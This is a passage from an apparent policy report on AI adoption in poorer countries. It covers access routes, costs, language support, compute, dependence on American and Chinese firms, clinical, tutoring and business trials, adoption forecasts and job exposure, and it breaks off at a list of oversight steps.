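In middle-income countries, technology workers and teachers account for nearly three-quarters of all AI use, according to Mahler and colleagues. Use in high-income countries is spread across many more occupations. Average AI use in a middle-income country can therefore rise while most workers' jobs stay the same.

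Programmers in middle-income countries may work with AI almost as much as those in high-income countries. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* finds that AI-related activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, is only slightly lower in middle-income countries than in high-income ones. Everyone else in middle-income countries could still be using AI very little.

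### How many firms use AI

About 23 percent of formal firms in India report using some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, published in October 2026. The gap is wider for more advanced uses.

These percentages count adopters, so they do not measure how much each firm uses AI. The Indian figure also leaves out unregistered businesses. And India is a lower-middle-income country with a large software industry, so its figure is a poor guide to AI use by firms in low-income countries.

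The *World Development Report 2026* says AI adoption by firms in developing countries has surged, "matching that of the United States". This fits the Indian figures better if it refers to the speed of the increase rather than the level. The World Bank also finds that developing countries still lag, and that the gaps are wider for complex uses and between small and large firms.

The World Bank finds that the kind of work people do explains part of the lag, but not all of it. Economists say a job is exposed to AI if AI could perform or assist with many of its tasks. An accountant's job is more exposed than a farmer's, so a country with many farmers and few accountants would use less AI even if its firms were just as willing to adopt it as firms elsewhere.

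Low exposure to AI may explain more of poorer countries' lag in using it than the usual measures suggest. Mahler and colleagues point out that a widely used exposure index is based on the tasks people do in each occupation in the United States. A clerk in a poorer country may spend more time on paper records and less on a computer, so the index probably overstates how much of that clerk's work AI could do. Correcting this would lower the exposure estimates for poorer countries even further.

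The World Bank finds that more productive and innovative firms, and those with better access to markets, are more likely to adopt AI and to use it in sophisticated ways. Firms that already had complementary digital technologies have also found it easier to adopt AI quickly. Firms that have not adopted AI mainly cite high costs and a lack of knowledge.

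## In what form AI arrives, and what field trials show

Most people in poor countries who use AI will use it through a service that someone else runs, such as a foreign company's chatbot, an assistant inside a messaging app, or a phone line they can call from a basic phone. Clinics, schools and firms can also run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and governments can buy systems for their own staff.

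| Route | What the user needs | Cost to the user | Who can change it or switch it off | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot app or website | Smartphone or computer, data, ability to read | Free with limits, or about $20 a month | The foreign company | Near the frontier on paid plans, lower on free ones |
| Assistant in a messaging app | Smartphone and a little data | Usually free | The local operator, the messaging company and the model's provider | Depends on the model, often high |
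| Voice or text service | Any phone | Free, or the price of a call or text | The local operator, the phone company and the model's provider | Can use a strong model, but only for short exchanges |
| Open-weight model on local hardware | Laptop or server, and someone to maintain it | No fee per use | Whoever runs it | Some months behind the frontier on large servers, far weaker on a phone |
| Government system | Often nothing, since officials use it | Free to the public | The government, within its contract with the supplier | Usually limited to one task |

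Some phone companies bundle chatbots with their data plans. In late 2025, Reliance Jio in India began giving eligible customers 18 months of Google's paid AI plan. Such bundles make the chatbot free for a while, but the companies decide when the free period ends and what customers pay afterward.

An AI assistant in WhatsApp is easy to start using because people already know the app, but relying on WhatsApp gives one more company the power to end the service. In January 2026, new WhatsApp rules ended access to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot through the app in most countries. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, kept its own assistant in the app.

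Voice and text services can reach the roughly two-thirds of adults in sub-Saharan Africa who have no smartphone. One such service, Ask Viamo Anything, uses a large model in the cloud to answer spoken questions over an ordinary phone call. The World Bank reports that new callers usually ask about one or two topics, while people who have used the service five to ten times ask about three to five. It sees this as a sign of growing trust, but people who found the service useless have presumably stopped calling, which could also explain the difference.

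Governments in lower-income countries mostly use predictive AI, which sorts cases or forecasts events instead of writing text. They typically use it to give early warning of disasters and to analyze maps and satellite images. A government can require a supplier to make its system work offline and keep data in the country, if its officials know enough to write these requirements into the contract.

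### What a subscription costs

ChatGPT's standard paid plan has long cost about $20 a month. At the top of the low-income group, income per person is $1,175 a year, or about $98 a month, so the plan would take 20 percent of the average person's income. In a country with half that income, it would take 41 percent. At the bottom of the high-income group, where income per person is about $1,200 a month, it would take 1.7 percent. Mobile data is an extra expense, and most people earn less than the average.

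Paying for each use is far cheaper than a subscription for someone who needs AI only occasionally. At Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in Nairobi, an AI assistant for clinicians cost about 4 cents per patient, so $20 would cover 500 patients. An organisation can pay this cost itself or pass it on to users in small charges, much as phone companies sold credit in small amounts.

Prices for a given level of ability have also fallen quickly. The World Bank reports that the price of output from a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 in 2022 to a few cents in 2024 for the same amount of text.

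### Running a model locally

A computer running an AI model has to hold the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, in memory. A billion parameters usually take up about 2 gigabytes (GB). According to the World Bank's rough guide, models with up to 10 billion parameters can run offline on a phone or laptop, those with 10 to 100 billion need a server, and larger ones need a data centre.

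The smallest model that could match the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters in 2022 but 3.8 billion in 2024. At the usual precision, the smaller model needs about 7.6 GB of memory. Storing each parameter in a quarter of the space reduces that to 1.9 GB, with some loss of quality. A good phone can hold this, but the cheapest smartphones have little memory to spare, and memory chips have become much more expensive.

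A model that does only one job can be much smaller. Nuru, an app that diagnoses crop diseases from a photograph of a leaf, works offline on a phone. It was more accurate than agricultural extension officers, whom governments send to advise farmers.

Running a model locally saves money only if enough people use it. If a server, its power and its upkeep cost $1,000 a month, and a commercial service costs 4 cents per patient, as it did at Penda, the server is cheaper only for a clinic network that sees more than 25,000 patients a month. A small clinic would do better to pay per patient, unless it has no reliable connection or must keep its data on site.

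### African and South Asian languages

BCG's *Advancing Africa's Digital and AI Future Through Investment* estimates that large language models support less than 2 percent of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages. The share of people covered is higher, because the supported languages tend to be the largest and many Africans also speak English, French or Arabic. But models can work badly even in supported languages. The World Bank reports that the largest models perform far worse in African languages than in English or French. The tests it cites were published in 2025, so the newest models may do better.

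Adegoke (2026) reports in *AI’s uncertain opportunity for Africa* that the absence of African languages from these models has become a major concern for the continent's policymakers and technology leaders. Companies have little commercial reason to add these languages, because adapting a model to each one costs money and many of the speakers can pay very little.

Models generally handle Hindi, Bengali and Urdu better than most African languages, because the three South Asian languages have hundreds of millions of speakers and far more digital text. South Asia's smaller languages have the same shortage of text as African ones. India's government has tried to help by giving a domestic company, Sarvam AI, the chips to train a model in Indian languages.

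Poor language support can also raise the price of using AI. Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. Systems designed mainly for English often split other languages into more tokens, so the same question and answer can cost more in Amharic than in English.

Developers can improve how a model handles one language without building a new model. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan organisation, adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model to Swahili and uses it to answer questions from pregnant women and new mothers by text message. On Nigerian Twitter, a small model trained specifically to find hate speech did better than a much larger general model, and Facebook could have used such a tool in Myanmar.

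### Little computing power, and much of it unused

The World Bank reports that Sub-Saharan Africa has only 0.6 percent of the world's data-centre capacity and that only 5 percent of the region's data centres are ready for AI. It compares the 0.6 percent with a population share of 18 percent, which is closer to the share for all of Africa, so the capacity figure may also cover the whole continent. The analyst Guy Zibi estimates that Africa has 500 to 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity (Okonji 2026, *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute*) and about 0.2 percent of the world's AI computing power (The Guardian Nigeria, *African infrastructure boom fails to close global ‘compute’ gap*).

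In June 2025, low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent of the world's capacity in data centres that rent space to other companies, while high-income countries had 77 percent, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*.

More data centres would not necessarily increase AI use. Techeconomy reports that outside South Africa, only about a third of Africa's existing capacity is in full use, because operators are building 10 to 20 years ahead of demand. *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*, from IFC, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, names unreliable power and poor connections as obstacles to investment.

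People can use AI without a data centre in their own country. Penda's assistant runs on an American company's model, and plain text needs little bandwidth. American companies supply an estimated 87 percent of the world's cloud computing exports, but low-income countries' share of those American exports rounds to zero for 2023. Local computing capacity matters more to organisations that must keep data in the country or want to run a large open-weight model themselves.

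### Dependence on American and Chinese companies

A company that sells access to its model over the internet can raise the price, replace the model or withdraw it. If Penda's supplier replaced the model, the clinics would need to test their assistant again, because trial results apply only to the version tested.

Open-weight models reduce this risk because a model is hard to take back once people have downloaded it. The best ones are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on an independent index on 3 December 2026. Countries that prefer not to rely on American companies may therefore depend on Chinese ones for improvements.

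American policy can also affect those improvements. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres in other countries. Unnamed sources told *The Business Times* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to this computing power entirely. A Kenyan organisation that had already downloaded Kimi could keep using it, but would wait longer for a better version.

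Companies can also stop publishing their models. The World Bank reports that the share of important new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. In November 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights.

Some frontier models are available only to approved organisations. Anthropic offers one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. The restriction makes no difference to a farmer or teacher, but it could matter to a bank or government agency in a poor country that needs the strongest tools to find weaknesses in its computer systems.

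### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

Only 0.2 percent of articles about AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care, according to the World Bank. Two large studies at Penda Health did so.

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda first gave the officers automatic reminders based on fixed rules, but these could not cover the variety of cases the officers saw. It later built AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The system automatically checks the notes during the visit and warns the officer about possible mistakes, but the officer can ignore the warnings.

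*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, whose model AI Consult uses, was a partner in the study. Doctors judged the errors from the clinicians' notes, so better notes could account for part of the improvement.

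The later trial measured what happened to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and followed them for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the group without it.

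The two groups of officers did not see equal numbers of patients at each clinic. At one clinic, for example, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the odds of treatment failure by 23 percent, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase. So the trial did not show that AI Consult improved patients' health in those two weeks.

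At 4 cents per patient, even a small benefit would be worth having. The central estimate is about 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. Using the model for 1,000 patients costs $40, so preventing each failure would cost about $8. This excludes the cost of building the software and training staff, and the estimate of 5 could easily be wrong.

Officers with AI did keep better records. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had AI. Antibiotic spending was also 15 cents lower per patient, a saving larger than the cost of the model, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

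The officers often failed to use good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the system's most serious warnings and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 percent. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72 percent of cases. A better model would help only if officers acted on more of its advice.

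Fourteen days is also too short to detect some benefits. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect and prescribed medicine. If the medicine prevented a later crisis, two weeks of data would not show it. Detecting an effect on deaths or hospital stays would also take more than 100,000 patients.

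Penda already audits its clinicians' work and keeps electronic records. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI might help more in clinics that start with lower standards. But many of those clinics would first need computers, steady power and a reliable internet connection.

### AI tutors in Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Ghana

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of AI tutoring for first-year senior secondary students in Nigeria. For six weeks, students in the programme practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. On a final test, they scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than students outside the programme, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

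That test also covered knowledge of AI and digital skills, which students could practise in the programme. The gain in English alone was 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 59th percentile.

The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* describes the overall gain as nearly two years of typical learning in six weeks. This implies that the students normally gain only about 0.15 standard deviations a year, so the figure is large partly because they usually learn little in school. At that rate, the gain in English was worth about a year and a half. The programme also gave students extra supervised lessons after school, which might have helped even without AI.

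A newer trial in Sierra Leone avoids much of this problem because students used AI during ordinary lessons. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) covered 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. In the classrooms that received the programme, teachers used Gemini in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Scores there rose by 0.26 standard deviations, although only 69 percent of the students used the tutoring feature. Google was testing its own product, but it published its plan for the trial in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results.

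Both trials needed computers and connections that many schools lack. In 2024, 32 percent of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68 percent had no consistent internet access. Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana, works by text message on basic phones. In a randomised trial, students used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months and gained nearly an extra year of learning. The running cost was about $5 per student.

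### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. Some received a business adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4, and others a standard business guide.

In the published version of the study, the adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10 percent worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. The estimates for each group are uncertain, but the difference between the groups is clearer.

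Stronger and weaker entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference in their results seems to come from which suggestions they followed. For example, a chatbot might suggest both advertising and cutting prices. A trader who knows her costs can tell if lower prices would lose money, but one who doesn't may cut them anyway. Entrepreneurs may therefore need some business skill to use the tool well, even though it is meant to make up for a lack of that skill.

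The tutoring programmes may have had more consistent results because teachers or a set curriculum decided what students worked on. An AI business adviser could offer similar guidance, for example by asking for a trader's costs before discussing prices. Newer models could do this better than GPT-4, though nobody has yet shown that such guidance would protect weaker businesses.

### Is small AI settling for less?

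The World Bank advises most developing countries to adapt existing AI to local needs instead of building frontier models. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, says in the Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) that these countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. Small tools also use less energy, and a tool that does only one task is easier to test, so people can more easily judge whether to trust it.

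The World Bank uses "small AI" for three things: a model with few parameters, a tool with one narrow task, and a large model that people can reach from a basic phone. Two of its five main examples, Rori and Ask Viamo Anything, use large models in the cloud. Gill's claim therefore holds for what a country has to own, but some of the best small AI still depends on large data centres elsewhere.

Small models do worse than large ones on complex or open-ended tasks, and they fail more often in unfamiliar conditions. One tool that screened for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. Another tool, Cough Against TB, flagged 9 in 10 people with tuberculosis from the sound of a cough. Whether that saves a clinic work also depends on how many healthy people it flags.

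Critics object that this advice leaves poor countries as customers of other people's technology. Wits University's *Why Africa’s SMEs need access to the infrastructure behind AI* (2026) argues that small African firms will stay at the "low-value consumer tier" unless they can get affordable energy, chips and cloud computing. BCG argues that Africa needs to produce AI and capture some of its value. Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa’s AI future* (2026) describes a debate between those who hope for leapfrogging and those who warn of a new extraction economy.

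As the critics say, using AI is different from earning money by producing it, but few poor countries could compete at the frontier. The largest American AI companies planned to spend over $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. High public debt also leaves developing countries little room for expensive AI industrial policies, according to the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*.

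Countries that adapt AI could eventually learn to produce it. Malaysia spent decades assembling and manufacturing computer chips before a local company launched the country's first 7-nanometre chip design in 2025. The World Bank hopes that small AI will work the same way, and describes "good enough" as a starting point. However, many countries that assemble products designed elsewhere never learn to design their own.

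The objection is stronger when applied to the quality of the tools people receive. Several of the clinical, tutoring and business trials described above used large commercial models (GPT-4, GPT-4o or Gemini), which at Penda cost only 4 cents per patient. A clinic with a working internet connection would save very little by choosing a weaker model, and could miss a serious illness. Where there is no connection, a small offline model may be the only one that works.

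## How fast AI will spread: forecasts and their assumptions

Forecasts of AI's spread often disagree because they are about different events. A new model can reach a poor country on the day of its release, while firms there may take decades to reorganise around it. On current trends, about 30 percent of working-age people in the Global South will use generative AI by 2030, roughly the share in the Global North today. Productive use will probably take longer. But some workers in poorer countries could lose their jobs because customers abroad have adopted AI, even before their employers do.

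### Four events to time

Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on work with Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of AI methods from the products built on them, early adoption, and the slower adaptation that follows. A similar division makes it easier to compare AI with earlier technologies.

| Event | Closest earlier case | What happened in that case |
|---|---|---|
| A model becomes available | 4G networks | Reached a country after about 2 years on average |
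| People use it | Mobile internet in Africa | Use rose from about 15 to 27 percent of people in nine years |
| Firms and agencies rebuild their work around it | Electric motors in American factories | Took about 40 years to deliver most of the gains |
| AI acts with little supervision | App lending in Kenya | Began in 2014, with no licensing rules until 2022 |

The World Bank's claim that AI is spreading faster than earlier general purpose technologies is clearly right about availability. The World Bank reports that more than 70 percent of ChatGPT's traffic came from the United States when OpenAI launched it in November 2022, but within six months half came from middle-income countries. Chatbots run on phones and networks that people already have, just as phone companies could add 4G to existing towers. But a chatbot, unlike a tower, can become unavailable overnight if its owner withdraws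 it.

Mobile internet is the best guide to how quickly people will start using AI, because most AI services require a smartphone, data and some ability to read. This comparison may be too pessimistic, since AI can also answer ordinary voice calls. The mobile money service M-Pesa, which worked on basic phones, had accounts equal to 70 percent of Kenya's adult population within four years. But M-Pesa solved a problem that most Kenyans already had, and many people may not have as clear a use for a chatbot.

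Firms in developing countries are further behind the United States in reorganising their work around AI than in trying it. In the World Bank's survey, 20 percent of formal firms in six developing countries had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34 percent in the United States. For AI agents and automated processes, the figures were 10 and 24 percent, or 14 and 42 percent among firms with at least 20 workers. Firms may catch up faster than the history of electrification suggests, because factory owners often waited for old buildings to wear out, while a firm can replace software in weeks. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start.

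Kenya's app lenders are only a partial precedent for AI that acts with little supervision, because their apps made one kind of decision and an AI agent can do many kinds of work. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss the possibility of a "drop-in worker", an autonomous AI that firms could use as widely as they use employees. Firms might not need to reorganise before using one, so the arrival of drop-in workers could come before the third event. Low wages would delay their use in poor countries, where replacing a clerk saves less money.

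### A forecast from two numbers

Microsoft estimates that 13.1 percent of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI in the first half of 2025 and 16.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The midpoints of these periods are 1.125 years apart. Two figures cannot determine a logistic curve's three unknowns (its ceiling, position and speed), so a forecaster has to choose the ceiling. A ceiling of 60 percent is slightly below the share of people in the Global South who had internet access in early 2026. Choosing 90 percent means assuming that nearly everyone will eventually get online and use AI.

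Rearranging the logistic formula gives a quantity that rises in a straight line:

ln(Y / (δ<sub>1</sub> − Y)) = δ<sub>2</sub> + δ<sub>3</sub>t

With a ceiling δ<sub>1</sub> of 60 percent, the calculation runs as follows:

1. In early 2025 the quantity was ln(13.1/46.9), or −1.275.
2. In mid-2026 it was ln(16.2/43.8), or −0.995.
3. It rose by 0.281 in 1.125 years, so the speed δ<sub>3</sub> is 0.250 a year.
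4. When the share reaches 30 percent, the quantity will be ln(30/30), or 0. It has 0.995 left to rise, which takes 4.0 years.

The table repeats this for a ceiling of 90 percent and for a much lower one.

| Ceiling | Speed per year | Share reaches 30 percent | Share in mid-2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.250 | After 4.0 years, in mid-2030 | 49% |
| 90% | 0.225 | After 3.7 years, in early 2030 | 61% |
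| 20% | 0.719 | Never | 20% |

The first two rows agree about 2030 because logistic curves with high ceilings look much alike early on. Their agreement doesn't show that the forecast is right, since the curve with a ceiling of 20 percent also passes exactly through both figures and never reaches 30 percent. A straight line through them would take five years to reach 30 percent.

Microsoft's two intermediate figures, 14.1 and 15.4 percent, hardly help to choose between the curves. The curves with ceilings of 60 and 90 percent both give 14.4 and 15.5 percent for those dates, and the curve with a ceiling of 20 percent gives 14.6 and 15.6 percent. A small error in the figure for early 2025 would also change the forecast. The curve with a ceiling of 60 percent would reach 30 percent after 3.4 years if the true figure was 12.6 percent, and after 4.8 years if it was 13.6 percent. Microsoft's switch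 from counting users over six months to counting them over three could have caused an error of that size.

More expensive smartphones or the end of free AI plans could also slow adoption. A popular AI service on basic phones would speed it up, although Microsoft's method might not detect the new users. The forecast provides little information about low-income countries, where only 32 percent of people use the internet. For 30 percent of people there to use AI online, nearly all current internet users would have to use it.

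If the forecast is roughly right, usage in the Global South will lag behind the North by about four years, which is short by past standards. Fink and colleagues report that Vietnam had as many personal computers per person in 1994 as the United States had in 1980, a lag of 14 years.

### Will the gap widen?

The North's share will also rise. The same kind of curve, fitted to the North's figures with a ceiling of 90 percent for both groups, puts its share at about 54 percent in mid-2030. The gap between the two groups would grow from 12.6 percentage points now to 22 in 2030, peak at about 24 in 2032 and then shrink.

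In the World Bank's main scenario, the gap in AI use between high-income countries and the rest widens from 24 percentage points to 46 by 2035. The starting gap is about twice Microsoft's, partly because the World Bank counts only ChatGPT users and few people in China use ChatGPT. The scenario assumes that use will reach 95 percent in high-income countries and 75 percent elsewhere by 2055, which would narrow the gap to 20 points. When one group starts later on an S-shaped adoption curve, the gap usually widens for a while, so the prediction that it will widen is more trustworthy than the figure of 46.

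*The Next Great Divergence* (2026), from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), compares AI to the steam engine, which helped split the world into rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century. UNDP accepts that AI can help countries leapfrog, but expects gaps to widen unless governments intervene, because countries start with different skills and infrastructure. In Asia and the Pacific, fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic spreadsheet calculation. UNDP also cites the One Laptop per Child programme, which delivered computers to schools that often lacked trained teachers, suitable lessons or reliable connections. The history of electricity and the internet supports this argument, since both reached many places long before people there could make full use of them.

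Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, a study from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated how much incomes might diverge. They assume that AI raises a country's productivity in proportion to

preparedness × exposure × access

Preparedness, an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, is 0.77 for the United States and 0.35 for low-income countries. Exposure is the share of workers in occupations that AI could strongly affect. In sectors whose output countries do not trade, such as education and health care, exposure is 0.67 in the United States and 0.47 in low-income countries. Access is 1 for a country that can obtain AI technology freely. With full access, low-income countries' productivity gain from AI in these sectors would therefore be (0.35 × 0.47)/(0.77 × 0.67), or 32 percent, of the American gain.

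Cerutti and colleagues then put these productivity gains into a model of the world economy. If AI is very productive, GDP after ten years is 5.4 percent higher in the United States and 2.7 percent higher in low-income countries. If it is less productive, the gains are 1.8 and 0.9 percent. If access to AI is halved for low-income countries and for emerging economies other than China, the American gain is more than three times the gain in low-income countries.

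The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, because poor countries score lower on both preparedness and exposure. A similar index of preparedness for financial services would probably have given Kenya a low score in 2006, the year before M-Pesa began. The predicted divergence is also modest. Gains of 5.4 percent in the United States and 2.7 percent in low-income countries would raise the ratio of their GDPs by 2.6 percent in a decade. The ratio of Western to other incomes grew about three times as fast, on average, between 1820 and 2000.

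The size of AI's benefits is far less certain than these figures suggest. Cerutti and colleagues cite two studies that use the same framework to estimate AI's effect on productivity over ten years. One estimates a gain of about 0.7 percent and the other 6.8 percent, because they use different assumptions about how many tasks AI will affect and how much money it will save.

### Could a decade do the work of a century?

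According to the World Bank (2026), AI could help developing countries make a century's progress in ten years if governments quickly improve power, connectivity, skills and institutions. The Bank argues that these countries are short of doctors, agricultural experts and skilled officials, and that training enough of them may take generations. AI can help less experienced people do expert work, let nurses or technicians take over some of a specialist's tasks, and make specialists more productive. In Bangladesh, for example, AI-based imaging raised the number of patients screened each day for diabetic eye disease by nearly 40 percent.

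The claim does not fit the World Bank's own growth estimates. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises developing countries' potential growth in the 2020s from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year. Potential growth is how fast an economy can grow when it makes full use of its workers and equipment. At the higher rate, these countries would grow as much in ten years as they otherwise would in twelve. The estimates assume that AI adoption stays at its current level. Faster adoption would raise them, but hardly by enough to fit a hundred years of growth into ten.

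The claim is more plausible for particular services. For example, a district with no eye specialist could start screening patients with AI long before it could train a specialist. But most of the conditions the World Bank attaches to the claim will take a long time to meet, especially better schooling and reliable power.

A more optimistic version of the argument is that AI can supply missing expertise and so build some of its own complements. AI coding tools let people with little programming experience make software, and AI can help governments organise records now scattered across documents and old computer systems. In Nigeria, 21 percent of firms that rely mainly on handwritten records already use some form of AI, usually a chatbot on a phone. Phone companies set a precedent by running their towers on generators instead of waiting for the grid.

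However, AI cannot supply every complement. It can translate, teach and write code, but it cannot give a clinic steady power or a trader the money to buy stock. The Kenyan trial of an AI business adviser showed that expert advice does not always make up for a lack of expertise. In the World Bank's survey of developing countries, firms with better-than-average management practices were 17 percent more likely to adopt AI.

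Firms may be able to learn some of these skills from each other. The World Bank cites a study of start-ups in a business support programme, in middle- and high-income countries, in which sharing examples of how other firms used AI increased adoption by 44 percent and almost doubled revenues. These start-ups are probably quicker to change than most firms, but such examples cost little to provide.

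### The case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform economies. A model can do well on tests and still be too unreliable for everyday work. Organisations change slowly, and safety requirements slow adoption where mistakes could cause serious harm. Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority* reports that Narayanan used radiologists as an example when applying this argument to low- and middle-income countries. There were more radiologists than ever a decade after a well-known prediction that AI would replace them. In Narayanan's view, a job is more than a list of tasks, and the hardest parts to automate lie at the boundaries between tasks.

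This argument fits the history of electric motors and the football makers of Sialkot well. It fits mobile phones and M-Pesa less well, because people could benefit from those without reorganising a business. Both kinds of spread can happen at once. Even if half the adults in India used a chatbot every day in 2035, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that most Indian firms had barely changed.

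A hospital with ten radiologists gains little from a tool that does only part of their job, but a clinic with no radiologist may gain a great deal. Poor countries could therefore have more reason than rich ones to adopt imperfect tools, although they have fewer specialists to catch the tools' mistakes.

A true drop-in worker would challenge the case for slow change more seriously, because firms would need much less reorganisation to use it. Barhoumi and colleagues describe an IMF workshop where participants considered two paths for the next five years, both assuming rapid technical progress. In one, regulation, infrastructure and slow-moving organisations hold adoption back. In the other, firms automate services and industry quickly, and more people lose their jobs early on. Participants concluded that advanced economies were better placed to gain on either path.

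Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to know what slow change will look like. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that a technology's effects on society are hard to foresee even three to five years ahead, and that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers.

### Which jobs AI could affect

Generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries, according to the World Bank. The gap is much smaller for jobs that it could make more productive, which account for 16.2 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 18.7 percent in high-income countries. The IMF uses a broader measure that includes both kinds of job. It classes up to 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies as highly exposed, compared with 42 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income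 countries.

These figures show that the immediate risk to jobs is greater in rich countries, which weakens UNDP's claim that AI's disruptions will fall hardest on the countries least prepared for them. UNDP's evidence is stronger on differences within countries. In a sample it cites, 4.7 percent of women's jobs were highly exposed to automation, compared with 2.4 percent of men's.

Few jobs in poorer countries are at risk, but those jobs are valuable. In Kenya, finance, information technology and professional services provided only 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. More jobs could also become exposed. The World Bank projects that by 2035 AI could affect about 25 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries if it improves moderately, but more than half if it becomes able to do manual work in farming and manufacturing.

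### When customers abroad adopt AI

A call centre in Manila can lose its contracts even if nobody in the Philippines uses AI, because its American customers can use AI instead. The job losses could therefore come as quickly as American companies adopt it.

Outsourced office work and call centres employ about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. AI can make these workers more productive as well as replace them. In one study cited by the World Bank, an AI assistant raised the output of customer support staff by 15 percent. If every outsourced worker gained that much and demand stayed the same, companies would need 13 percent fewer workers, or about 170,000 fewer in the Philippines. Lower costs might instead bring in more business, so this estimate illustrates the risk and is not a forecast.

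More direct evidence comes from South Asia, where the World Bank compared job postings at about 196,000 firms before and after ChatGPT's release. Postings at firms with high exposure to AI fell by 1.6 percent relative to those at firms with low exposure. The effect was larger at local branches of multinational companies, which can easily move work between countries, and smaller at firms with no foreign customers. Monthly postings fell by about 20 percent for the white-collar occupations that AI could most easily replace. These figures measure hiring, so they do not show how many people lost existing jobs.

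Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. On one large freelance platform, the number of jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 percent in 2025. Other studies found that AI increased outsourcing or had no measurable effect. Across low- and middle-income countries as a whole, the World Bank found no statistically significant fall in postings for jobs that AI could replace, but did find one in high-income countries. The losses so far seem concentrated in places that sell office work abroad.

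Some countries gain from AI investment elsewhere. South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, the leading exporters of AI hardware, beat the IMF's growth forecasts for the first quarter of 2026 by an average of 4.4 percentage points, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). The rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points, and the outlook worsened for low-income countries with less exposure to AI. Investment in AI can also make borrowing more expensive. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, modelled AI's possible effects on Asian economies and found that higher borrowing costs initially slow growth in the poorer ones, which also adopt AI later. They expect the resulting divergence to be temporary but possibly long-lasting.

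## Where oversight of AI failures is weakest

Some AI systems will fail wherever people use them, and countries differ in how quickly they can find and correct the failures. Oversight capacity breaks down into five steps:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone traces it to the AI system.
3. The victim, or someone acting for her, finds a public body that will take the complaint.
4. That body can make the company or agency change the system.
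5. The victim receives compensation.

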